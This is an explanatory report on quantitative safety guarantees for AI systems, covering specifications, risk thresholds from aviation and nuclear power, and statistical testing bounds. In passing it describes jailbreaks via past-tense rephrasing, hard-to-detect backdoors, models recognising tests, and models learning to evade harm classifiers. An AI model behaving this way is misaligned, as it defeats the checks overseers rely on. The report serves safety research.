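# Quantitative safety guarantees for AI systems: methods, reach and funding

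## What a quantitative safety guarantee says

A quantitative safety guarantee is a claim that a system breaks a stated rule with at most a given probability, under stated assumptions and with stated evidence. Systems in mature safety-critical industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, often have to meet such a numerical threshold. Some AI safety researchers want the same kind of claim for AI systems, including frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

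Written out in full, the claim has seven parts:

> Under assumptions A, in situations D, the probability that system S breaks specification φ within time T is at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ.

A lift in a block of flats can illustrate these terms. The system S consists of the car, doors, brake and control box. The specification φ is a precise statement of acceptable behaviour, for example that the car never moves while its doors are open. D is the range of situations the claim covers, such as ordinary trips with up to eight people aboard, but not moving a piano. T is the period, perhaps one trip or one year, and ε is the upper limit on the probability of failure over that period. The assumptions A are the other conditions the argument depends on, such as a mechanic servicing the brake every month.

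The same guarantee can look very different depending on the choice of T. Suppose ε is one in a million per trip, and the lift makes 200 trips a day, or 73,000 a year. Adding up the per-trip bounds gives a ceiling of 7.3%, or about one in fourteen, for the year.

The remaining term, δ, describes the procedure that produced ε, not the lift itself. If the manufacturer got ε by watching a sample of trips, luck could have made a bad lift look good. A confidence level of 95% (δ = 0.05) means that if the manufacturer repeated the procedure many times on fresh samples, the resulting ceiling would be true at least 95% of the time. Even a tiny ε is worth very little if δ is one half, because the procedure could then produce a false ceiling up to half the time.

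### Neural networks and language models

Most of the systems discussed here are neural networks, which are mathematical functions built from layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The weights and constants are the network's parameters. A training procedure sets them by running the network on examples, measuring its errors and adjusting the parameters to reduce them.

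A language model is a network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software usually picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The same prompt can therefore get different answers, so a failure probability is meaningful even for a single prompt. Most current models use the transformer architecture, whose "attention" mechanism gives more weight to the parts of the input that matter most for the output. Developers first train the model on a vast amount of data (pre-training) and then refine it, partly with human feedback (post-training).

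Customers rarely use a model on its own. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. An AI agent adds tools, such as a browser, that let the model act. A guarantee has to specify which of these is S, because a filter can block a bad output from the model and a tool can turn one into an action.

Anyone with access to a model's parameters has the complete function it computes, and can in principle prove theorems about it. In practice, the function is enormous and contains no readable list of rules to check. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that general-purpose models have billions or trillions of parameters, with information spread across many neurons, and that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output.

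### Three kinds of claim

A value for ε can come from a proof about every input in a set, a probability calculation inside a model, or testing. The results can look alike when written down.

**A proof can cover every input in a set.** Here D is that set, and the claim is that S meets φ on each input in it. For example, an engineer might prove that an image classifier still labels one photograph "stop sign" after any alteration that changes no pixel by more than 2%. Within that set ε is zero, and so is δ, because the proof involves no sampling. The proof covers rare inputs and inputs chosen by an attacker as fully as ordinary ones. But the set is narrow. A photograph with a sticker on the sign is probably outside it, and the proof doesn't show what the classifier would do with that photograph.

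**A probability proved relative to a model.** Many rules concern what happens in the world after the system acts, so the engineer needs a mathematical description of the surroundings, such as how far a sensor errs or how people move. The engineer can then calculate or prove the probability of breaking φ, but how well the description fits the world remains an open question. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple way to include this doubt in the final figure. If a system provably meets its specification over n steps relative to the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most η at each step, then one should believe that the system will meet the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − η)ⁿ. With 1,000 steps and η of one in 10,000, a proof of perfect safety inside the model supports only about 90% confidence in safety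 in the real world. To reach 99.9% over the same number of steps, η has to fall to one in a million, and somebody has to justify that number by means other than the proof.

**A statistical bound from samples.** The tester draws situations from D, runs the system, counts the failures and computes an upper bound on the failure rate. D is now a probability distribution, so it matters how often each situation comes up as well as which situations are possible. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without the test driver intervening, and conclude that its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles in the same operating domain. "Probably" is justified, but the record supports the claim with only about 63% confidence. If failures occurred independently at a true rate of exactly one per million miles, the vehicle would still complete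 a million miles without a failure about 37% of the time. Reaching 95% confidence would take roughly three million miles without a failure.

Driving more miles does not make the assumption about the operating domain more reliable. The same authors point out that human drivers may start to drive more aggressively around autonomous vehicles once they are used to them. This is a distribution shift, a difference between test conditions and conditions of use, and it can make the figure wrong even if the vehicle has not changed. With language models, the system itself may respond to being tested, in which case its behaviour in tests does not represent its behaviour in use. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real deployment.

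### When the same ε means different things

Two makers of warehouse robots might each claim that their robot hits a person in at most one shift in 1,000. One has proved this in a mathematical model of the warehouse. The other has run 3,000 test shifts without a collision, which is just enough to support the figure with 95% confidence if the shifts are independent and typical.

Suppose the first maker's model assumes that people move at no more than two metres a second. If a worker runs, the proof does not cover that shift. The second maker's tests included runners about as often as they turn up, whether or not any engineer thought of them. But if the warehouse rearranges its shelves, the first maker can put the new layout into the model and try the proof again, while the second maker's 3,000 shifts took place in the old layout.

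The same ε can also describe failures that are distributed very differently. A failure rate of one shift in 1,000 could mean a small risk spread evenly over all shifts, or a robot that always hits a worker who kneels in a certain aisle, where somebody kneels once in a thousand shifts. The second case is far more dangerous for the worker who has to kneel there.

This matters in practice for language models, because users choose the inputs. A developer might show that a chatbot gives dangerous instructions in at most one of 10,000 ordinary conversations, but a user who has found a wording that works can type it every time. The wording can be simple. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get around a model's safety training. The developer's figure can therefore be correct for ordinary users and almost useless for estimating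 the risk from a determined attacker. To cover the attacker, D would have to include everything the attacker might try. The developer would then need something closer to a proof over a set, or would have to have skilled people attack the system in tests and assume that real attackers do no better.

### Sound bounds and vacuous bounds

A method is sound if, under its assumptions, it never declares an unsafe system safe. If the method bounds a probability, this means the true value is never higher than the bound. A sound method may still fail to show that a safe system is safe.

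Most sound methods use over-approximation, which means they consider every behaviour the real system can show and possibly some that it cannot. For example, to prove that a robot will not reach a doorway in the next five seconds, an engineer can draw a circle around the robot with a radius of its top speed times five seconds. If the doorway lies outside the circle, the robot cannot get there in time, but if it lies inside, the test is inconclusive because the robot may be facing a wall. A tighter shape would settle more cases but take more computation.

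A bound is vacuous if it is so loose that it is true but uninformative. For example, the probability of failure is at most 1 for every system. An informative bound can also become vacuous when it is added up over many uses. If the lift's ceiling were one in 10,000 per trip, adding up 73,000 trips would give a ceiling of 7.3 for the year, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. The value of a method therefore depends on the size of its bound at the scale on which people will use the system, as well as on its soundness.

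Statistical bounds can, by design, be false up to a fraction δ of the time even when every assumption holds, so they are not sound in this strict sense.

### The case for asking for guarantees

The best-known call for such claims about AI is the 2024 paper by Dalrymple and sixteen colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. They define a "Guaranteed Safe AI system" as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from three components: a world model (a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings), a safety specification, and a verifier, which checks the system against the specification relative to the world model. They require the specification to encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally settled by collective deliberation. The verifier's output must be quantitative, such as a proof certificate or a probabilistic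 bound. The world model must cover every potential future effect relevant to the specification, over-approximating where feasible.

The formal definition, given in an appendix, is a tuple ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩. The policy π turns past observations and actions into probabilities for the next action. The world model m gives, for each state and action, a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, and the verifier V computes or estimates that number. The system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible set. In the seven-part form, π is the system S, ψ covers both φ and T, the permissible set determines ε, and m includes D and much of A. The tuple has no separate term for δ, although the authors allow verifiers that use randomness.

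This definition is narrower than the general form in one way, since it excludes a bound from test results alone, with no world model behind it. It is looser in another, because it admits "asymptotic" guarantees, which are estimates that converge on the right answer as computation grows. Such an estimate can be badly wrong when someone has to make a decision. The paper seems to account for this in its ranking of verifiers by strength, where strong guarantees need at least a known limit on how much remains unchecked after a finite run.

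They compare AI systems to aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices, which have to pass exceptionally rigorous certification, and say some AI systems may soon be at least as critical to safety. Above some threshold of risk or capability, they argue, developers should have to demonstrate that their systems are safe. Expressing safety as a number would also let society set a required level, for example a maximum frequency of accidents of a given size.

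They then argue that testing alone cannot meet that burden, because finding no failures is weak evidence that none exist. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. In the extreme case, someone could plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. The authors do count careful testing as a source of bounds, but they doubt that its assumptions will hold for systems that can recognise a test, or over long periods in which the use of AI itself changes the conditions.

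Their historical parallel is bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The parallel is better evidence that a theory would be valuable than that one will come soon. Bridge builders came to understand why a bridge holds, but nobody has a comparable explanation of why a large language model produces the output it does.

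### The position in 2026

Two years after the call, the methods do not work for the systems that prompted it. In May 2026, an international meeting in Singapore updated a shared agenda for AI safety research, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. According to the agenda, current models and methods for quantitative verification do not allow strong assurances about how frontier systems behave, though continued work may yield practical techniques. The contributors see a role for proofs about things around the model, such as the code it writes, the software that connects it to tools, and the measures that contain it.

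Bengio and colleagues had come to much the same view in February. They write that computer scientists cannot yet provide "robust, quantifiable assurances" that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. Mathematical proofs, they say, assume that test conditions match deployment conditions, are untested against many types of adversary, and do not scale to large models. They also report significant debate among experts over how promising formal verification is.

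The groups behind these two verdicts overlap, so the verdicts are not independent. Bengio chaired the report and sat on the steering committee in Singapore with Tegmark, and Russell had an advisory or steering role in both. But all three had signed the 2024 call for guarantees, so they had good reason to report a working method for frontier models if one existed.

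## Stating what must not happen and how rarely

Before anyone can prove or estimate a failure rate, someone has to write a specification, φ, and choose an acceptable probability of failure, ε. Writing φ is mostly technical, while choosing ε means deciding how much harm people should accept. The two depend on each other, because a tiny ε is meaningless if nobody can apply φ consistently.

### From a worry to a rule

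Some worries can be turned almost directly into rules. An engineer worried about mid-air collisions can require two aircraft to always stay at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. A programmer worried about memory errors can require a program to read only addresses inside the block it has reserved. Both rules depend only on things a machine can measure, so two people looking at the same record will agree on whether the system broke the rule. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers who design automatic controllers routinely write such specifications, for example to keep a drone inside a safe region.

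Even a short request can be ambiguous. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of the instruction "remove duplicates" for the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One reader would keep a single 2 and return 1, 2, 3, 4. Another would drop every number that occurs twice and return 1, 3, 4. A formal rule removes the ambiguity, but the rule itself can contain mistakes. In another of Lahiri's examples, the language model GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required that everything in the result appear in both lists and that nothing appear twice. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", yet a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. An automated check found the gap, and the repair added a requirement that every element common to both lists appear in the result.

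Safety rules can have the same kind of gap. For example, the rule "The robot never touches a person" does not forbid the robot from dropping a crate on someone.

Lahiri argues that only the user can say whether a specification is right, so the aim should be to ask the user a few good questions. TiCoder generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which output is correct. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used benchmark problems, where a developer can recognise the right output at a glance.

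Stating what must not happen is much harder when the worry is that a chatbot will give dangerous help. As Dalrymple and colleagues point out, whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the world. The same dose of a medicine may cure one person and kill another, so a rule against harmful advice needs a very detailed world model. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. In borderline cases, people also dispute whether anyone was harmed.

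A developer could write a narrower rule, such as one that forbids instructions for making any substance on a published list. Such a rule is easier to check but permits everything not on the list. The developer could also apply the rule to a different part of the system. Nobody can write down exactly which images show a pedestrian, but an engineer can require that the car as a whole not hit one. Similarly, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, regardless of what a chatbot tells the customer. Both approaches cover only the dangers that somebody thought of, and Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

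### When a classifier or a rating stands in for harm

A developer who wants a figure for "dangerous help" in general will usually use a proxy, such as a classifier (a model that labels each answer harmful or harmless) or a panel of human raters. The guarantee then limits how often the classifier or raters label an answer harmful, which can differ from how often harm occurs.

If the classifier misses a share m of the harmful answers and flags at most a share ε of all answers, the true rate of harmful answers is at most ε/(1 − m). With m at 10%, a ceiling of one in a million rises to about 1.1 in a million, a negligible increase.

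However, m depends on which answers the chatbot produces. Suppose 100 answers in a million are harmful and the classifier catches 90 of them. If the developer uses the classifier to filter answers and then uses it again to measure the result, the measured failure rate is zero, but ten harmful answers in a million still reach users. The classifier misses all ten, so m is now 100% and the formula no longer gives a ceiling.

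Training a model against the classifier can have the same effect more gradually, because the model can lower its flag rate either by becoming safer or by wording harmful answers so that the classifier misses them. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which Dalrymple and colleagues quote as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". They conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate if the system it constrains is good at planning or optimising.

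Human raters have a similar weakness, because they can only judge what they see and understand. A rater without medical training may well prefer a confident, friendly answer with the wrong dose to a hesitant answer with the right one. Developers can train a model to predict people's preferences, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that even unlimited data from most sources would not determine a single set of preferences, and that the resulting model is hard to inspect.

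Comparing the stand-in with a slower, better judgement reveals the loss. For example, the developer could send a random sample of unflagged answers to specialists. If flags fall tenfold over a year while the specialists keep finding harm at the same rate, the chatbot has probably learned to get past the classifier. This check works for common failures, but for a failure rate of one in a million, the specialists would have to read millions of answers.

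Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need some kind of formal target, so the difficulty is not specific to guarantees. They also expect AI to help by proposing and criticising specifications and by finding cases where two candidate specifications conflict. TiCoder already finds such cases for small programs. It is less clear how well this would work for harms that take years to appear or that the user cannot recognise.

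### Harm compared with doing nothing

Some harm would happen whether or not the AI system existed. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), therefore gives the example of a specification that limits how likely harm may be when measured against a "do-nothing counterfactual". One natural way to write this is as a difference:

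> P(harm if the system acts) − P(harm if it does nothing) ≤ ε

Suppose an AI system controls part of a power grid. If the chance of a blackout in a given week is 0.500% without the system and 0.502% with it, the system adds 0.002 percentage points. If ε limited the total chance of a blackout instead of this increase, blackouts caused by storms would count against the system, and no controller could meet an ε below the background rate.

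Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue for stating increases in risk in absolute terms rather than as ratios. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

The result depends heavily on what counts as doing nothing. If human operators ran the grid before, "nothing" could mean that they carry on or that nobody is at the controls. Almost any controller looks safe compared with nobody at the controls. Koessler and colleagues raise the same problem for frontier models, where the baseline might or might not include the AI systems already on the market. If it included the systems that competitors are expected to release, each company could behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

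Limiting only the difference in risk with and without the system also permits trade-offs. A controller that prevents ten blackouts and causes nine new ones would pass. If the people affected by the nine would object, φ has to limit the harm the system causes separately from the harm it prevents. Only one of the two outcomes, with the system or without it, ever happens, so at least one of the probabilities has to come from a world model or from comparable cases.

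### Targets in aviation and nuclear power

Civil aviation has the best-known numerical targets. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration for makers of large aeroplanes, sorts failure conditions by their effects and gives each class an acceptable probability:

| Class | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
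| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the crew | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

The average is the number of times the failure is expected to occur over the working lives of all aircraft of that type, divided by their total flight hours. A rate of 10⁻⁹ means one occurrence in a billion flight hours. The FAA describes a failure this rare as one not expected during the entire operational life of the type.

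The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the one-in-a-billion figure by dividing up a limit for the whole aircraft. The aim is for all of an aircraft's systems together to cause less than one accident in ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that total, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. The 100 is an assumption, so the figure for a single failure is less certain than it looks.

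The FAA requires more than a low calculated probability. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, and a calculation alone generally cannot show that a failure is "extremely improbable", because such calculations are too uncertain. For complex electronics and software, the guidance also calls for "development assurance", a disciplined process for finding mistakes in requirements and design. The guidance excludes sabotage from its definition of external events. These points matter when applying the 10⁻⁹ figure to AI, because a chatbot's dangerous answers are more like design mistakes or the results of sabotage than like the failure of a worn-out part.

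Nuclear regulators set limits per year. Koessler and colleagues report that the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Between two such limits, a common rule in the UK and elsewhere requires the operator to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" by reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

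The Dutch nuclear limit is reportedly stricter for larger accidents. It allows a yearly probability of at most 10⁻⁵/N² for an accident that kills 10 × N people. An accident that kills ten people may therefore have a yearly probability of up to one in 100,000, while one that kills 100 people must be a hundred times less likely, at one in ten million.

These numbers are less scientific than they may appear. According to Koessler and colleagues, most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries, some looked at the risks people already accept in activities such as driving, and few did a systematic cost-benefit analysis. In one survey they cite, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion across industries and countries.

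### Tolerable risk from AI

Koessler and colleagues propose that limits for AI take a similar form. For example, the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. They leave X and Y blank. Their contribution is a procedure, in which a company or regulator:

1. defines a risk threshold, meaning a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm;
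2. maps the routes by which a model could lead to that harm;
3. works out which model capabilities would push the risk over the threshold unless the developer adds safeguards.

In practice, those capabilities then trigger safety measures, because testers can measure what a model can do far more reliably than they can estimate the resulting harm. The main reason to base these triggers on a risk threshold is that the threshold directly concerns harm to society. A company that sets one in advance will also find it harder to decide, after seeing a risk estimate, that the risk was acceptable all along.

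Developers have mostly skipped the first step. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, but the wording let them define those thresholds by capabilities instead of by risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades the companies' published safety policies, gives one developer a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance. That developer says it will not tolerate certain risks of "severe harm" but does not define the term further. The graders ask for a maximum for each kind of risk, ideally stated as the probability of a given number of deaths or amount of economic damage.

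### From a yearly tolerance to a rate per action

Society's tolerance for a harm is usually a rate per year, while engineers test or prove things about single actions. Dividing the yearly rate by the number of actions in a year gives the tolerable rate per action.

Suppose a regulator accepts one severe event in 10,000 years from a system that takes a billion actions a year. The yearly tolerance is 10⁻⁴, so the permitted failure rate is

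> 10⁻⁴ ÷ 10⁹ = 10⁻¹³ per action,

or one in ten trillion. This does not require the failures to be independent, because the probability of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the separate probabilities. If failures come in clusters, 10⁻¹³ is stricter than necessary, but still safe.

To compare this with aviation, suppose each action takes one second. A billion actions then take about 278,000 hours, and the tolerance is 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour of operation. That is about three times as strict as the FAA's figure for a single catastrophic failure condition, so the target is not far outside the standards of other industries. But supporting it with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 30 trillion actions without a failure.

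The answer is sensitive to several choices:

- **Which actions count.** If only one action in a million could possibly cause the event, 1,000 actions a year share the tolerance, and each may fail with probability 10⁻⁷. Somebody then has to show that the rest really are harmless.
- **How many kinds of event share the tolerance.** With 100 kinds, as in the aviation budget, each gets 10⁻¹⁵ per action.
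- **How much people use the system.** Ten times as many actions require a rate ten times lower, so a guarantee can expire because a product is popular.
- **How many developers there are.** If ten companies each use up a tolerance of one event in 10,000 years, society should expect about one in 1,000 years.

### Who sets the number

A company that releases a model gets the revenue, while other people bear much of the risk. Koessler and colleagues therefore argue that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies to decide how much risk to tolerate. Dalrymple and colleagues call for collective deliberation, and Ammann's programme is interested in ways for diverse groups to hold it and in mathematical bargaining methods for combining their preferences when they disagree.

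The practical argument for letting companies set risk thresholds is that they know most about their models and how people use them. Regulators would need a lot of expertise to check a company's estimates, although they hold information that companies lack, such as intelligence about potential attackers. Companies also can't put off the decision until regulators act, because releasing a model means accepting some level of risk, whether or not they write down a number. Koessler and colleagues therefore say that companies should set thresholds if regulators do not. That seems right as a stopgap, provided the companies publish the numbers so that others can dispute them. Even a national regulator's threshold would leave many users unrepresented, because people use these models all over the world and the regulator answers to only one country.

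### Whether a precise number misleads

Some doubts about numerical tolerances concern how reliably the risk can be estimated. AI has caused few severe incidents, so estimates rest largely on modelling and expert judgement. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could exploit this uncertainty to produce the low figure they want, with "an added veneer of plausibility". Defining the harm vaguely adds to the uncertainty. If two careful panels of raters disagree about 2% of a chatbot's answers, a claim that at most 0.01% of its answers are harmful depends mainly on which panel the developer asked.

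Koessler and colleagues reply that people have to decide how much risk to accept anyway, and that without a number they do so implicitly. Until estimates improve, the researchers would use risk thresholds to inform decisions but not to determine them. They would also have regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors. Aviation offers a precedent for leaving some risks without a numerical target. The FAA exempts some cabin safety equipment, such as emergency lighting, from its probability targets because it could not define suitable evacuation scenarios in which to test compliance, and it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

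For AI, the objection is strongest against a single figure for "harm" and much weaker against a figure for a defined event, such as a cyberattack that causes more than a stated amount of damage. Where the definition remains vague, a developer can count every disputed case as a failure. In the example of the two panels, the ceiling would then be at least 2%, which is a weaker guarantee than 0.01% but would hold whichever panel was right.

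## Bounding a failure rate by testing

The most direct way to get a value for ε is to run the system many times and count how often it breaks the specification. The tester needs no access to the system's internals, so the method works for a language model as well as for a brake. The resulting bound is valid only if the tests are drawn independently from the situations D and someone can tell whether each test failed.

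### A record without failures

Suppose the system fails with probability p on each use. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a ceiling from a clean record, the tester finds the value of p at which such a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When the failure rate p is small, the chance of n tests without a failure, (1 − p)ⁿ, is very close to e^(−pn). Setting this to 5% makes pn about ln 20, or 3.0, so the ceiling on the failure rate is about 3/n. A system with a higher failure rate would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time, which gives the ceiling its 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is common in medicine. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts how Hanley and Lippman-Hand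 stressed in 1983 that seeing no complications does not justify concluding that the risk is zero.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the ceiling on the failure rate is 0.1% at 95% confidence. Lowering it to one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. Raising the confidence to 99.9% changes the ceiling from 3/n to 6.9/n, where n is the number of tests. Keeping the same ceiling then takes only 2.3 times as many tests, whereas making it ten times lower at the same confidence takes ten times as many.

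A system that meets the target can still fail the test. If its true failure rate is exactly one in a million, it has only a 5% chance of passing three million tests without a failure. For a 90% chance, the developer needs a system that fails no more than about once in 28 million uses, a rate about 28 times lower than the target.

A failure rate of one in a million may also be too high. A product with a billion uses a day would fail 1,000 times a day at that rate, and the ceiling from 3,000 clean tests would allow a million failures a day. To show that the expected number is at most one a day, the developer would need about three billion clean tests, equal to three days of the product's traffic.

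### When some tests fail

The same reasoning works if the tester sees k failures. The ceiling is then the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have only a 5% chance of occurring. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, and for rare failures it is approximately a fixed multiple of 1/n:

| Failures seen | Ceiling at 95% confidence | With 3,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 0.10% |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 0.16% |
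| 3 | 7.8/n | 0.26% |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 0.57% |
| 30 | 40.7/n | 1.36% |

A tester who sees one failure can still support a claim that the failure rate is at most one in a million, but this takes about 4.7 million tests instead of the three million needed with no failures.

For rare failures, the bound depends heavily on the choice of formula. *COIN* (2025), a method that lets a model answer only the questions on which it is certain enough, can bound the error rate with either Clopper–Pearson or Hoeffding's inequality. Hoeffding's inequality adds √(ln(1/δ)/2n) to the observed failure rate. With 3,000 clean tests, this gives a ceiling of 2.2%, about 22 times the ceiling from the rule of three. A ceiling of one in a million would take about 1.5 trillion clean tests.

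These figures assume that the tester chose n in advance and counted every result. A developer who tests 20 unsafe versions, each with a 5% chance of passing, has a 64% chance of at least one passing. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers the related possibility that developers have already calibrated their systems to pass the test.

Fixing a fault also changes the system. Rerunning the same 3,000 prompts without a failure mostly shows that the developer fixed the failures those prompts had revealed. To keep the bound, the tester has to draw new prompts and count only the tests run since the last change. If a developer updates a language model every month, the tester has to start again every month.

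### Earlier limits in software and driving

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes this problem for a computer that may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours. Budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies, which would take about 114,000 years on average to produce one failure when run together. Even 10,000 copies would take 114 years.

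They also asked whether engineers could test less by finding bugs, fixing them and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli's calculation has an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. A chatbot is closer to this exception than a flight computer, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. But they warned that a tester must also check whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. Checking is an even bigger obstacle when the output is medical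 advice.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. For an observer who starts with no knowledge, the probability that software survives another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is

> t₀ / (t₀ + t)

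If an observer has no strong prior belief about how reliable the software is, a period without failures gives it a 50% chance of running for the same length of time again before it fails. For the median time to the next failure to be a billion hours, the observer has to watch the software run for a billion hours without failing. A strong prior belief can shorten the test, but then most of the confidence comes from the belief.

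The same authors examined whether a developer's record could justify such a belief. If a development method has produced n successful systems in n attempts, an observer who began with no knowledge should give the next system a success probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten therefore leave a 1 in 12 chance that the next system fails. Even this estimate holds only if the next project resembles the earlier ones. An AI developer that has released ten models without a catastrophe has no stronger grounds for confidence, especially if the eleventh is much more capable.

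*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars, starting from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that autonomous vehicles have no higher a death rate would take 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. If a fleet were 20% safer than human drivers, showing that it was safer would take about five billion miles, and the test would have only a 50% chance of succeeding. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish the death rate by test driving before release, although a few million miles could be enough to establish injury and crash rates.

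Both halves of that conclusion have held up fairly well. Waymo (2026) reports more than 220 million miles without a human driver through March 2026, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. The company's figures imply about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 50. With three events, the ceiling is 7.8 divided by 220 million miles, or about 0.035 crashes per million miles. Waymo's human benchmark is 0.23, so luck probably doesn't explain the difference.

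But Waymo drove these miles after putting the cars into service. It also counts deaths together with serious injuries, so the result does not establish a death rate. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars travel only on urban roads that have been mapped in advance. The figures are strong evidence about injuries on those roads, but much weaker evidence about deaths or unfamiliar roads.

### Conformal prediction

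The methods described so far measure a finished system. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, instead uses test data to adjust a system's output to meet a chosen error rate. It returns a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a stated probability.

Suppose a model suggests diagnoses, and a hospital wants the correct diagnosis to be in the set at least 90% of the time:

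1. The hospital collects 99 past cases that the model did not see in training and whose correct diagnoses are known.
2. It scores each case by how implausible the model found the correct diagnosis, for example by taking 1 minus the probability the model gave it.
3. It sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as a threshold. In general, with n cases and a permitted error rate α, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
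4. For a new patient, it returns every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its correct diagnosis is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among them, so it has a 90% chance of being in the first 90. This holds even if the model is poor or its probabilities are badly wrong, but a poor model will return large sets, and a set containing every diagnosis is useless even though it meets the guarantee.

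The 90% is an average over patients. If one patient in nine is a child, the sets could contain the correct diagnosis for 95% of adults and only 50% of children. The hospital can calibrate separately for children if it has enough cases from them. The guarantee also averages over possible sets of calibration cases. With 99 cases, the true coverage of the hospital's threshold will typically differ from 90% by about three percentage points.

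### Conformal risk control

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to losses other than missing the correct answer. The loss must have a known maximum, and tightening the control must never increase the loss.

For example, a developer puts a filter on a chatbot and wants at most 1% of conversations to end with a harmful answer reaching the user. The developer collects n conversations, has specialists judge the chatbot's answers, and counts how many harmful ones would get through at each setting of the filter. The developer then chooses the least strict setting such that, at that setting and every stricter one,

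> (harmful answers let through + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 conversations and α at 1%, the filter may let at most nine end in harm. The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the worst possible result in the next conversation. If that conversation comes from the same source as the others, the probability that it ends in harm is at most 1%, averaged over the possible calibration samples.

This formula also limits how small α can be. Even if the filter lets nothing harmful through, the left-hand side is 1/(n + 1), so a target of one in a million needs at least 999,999 conversations. The rule of three needs about three million because it gives 95% confidence in the ceiling for a particular system, while conformal risk control bounds only the average failure rate.

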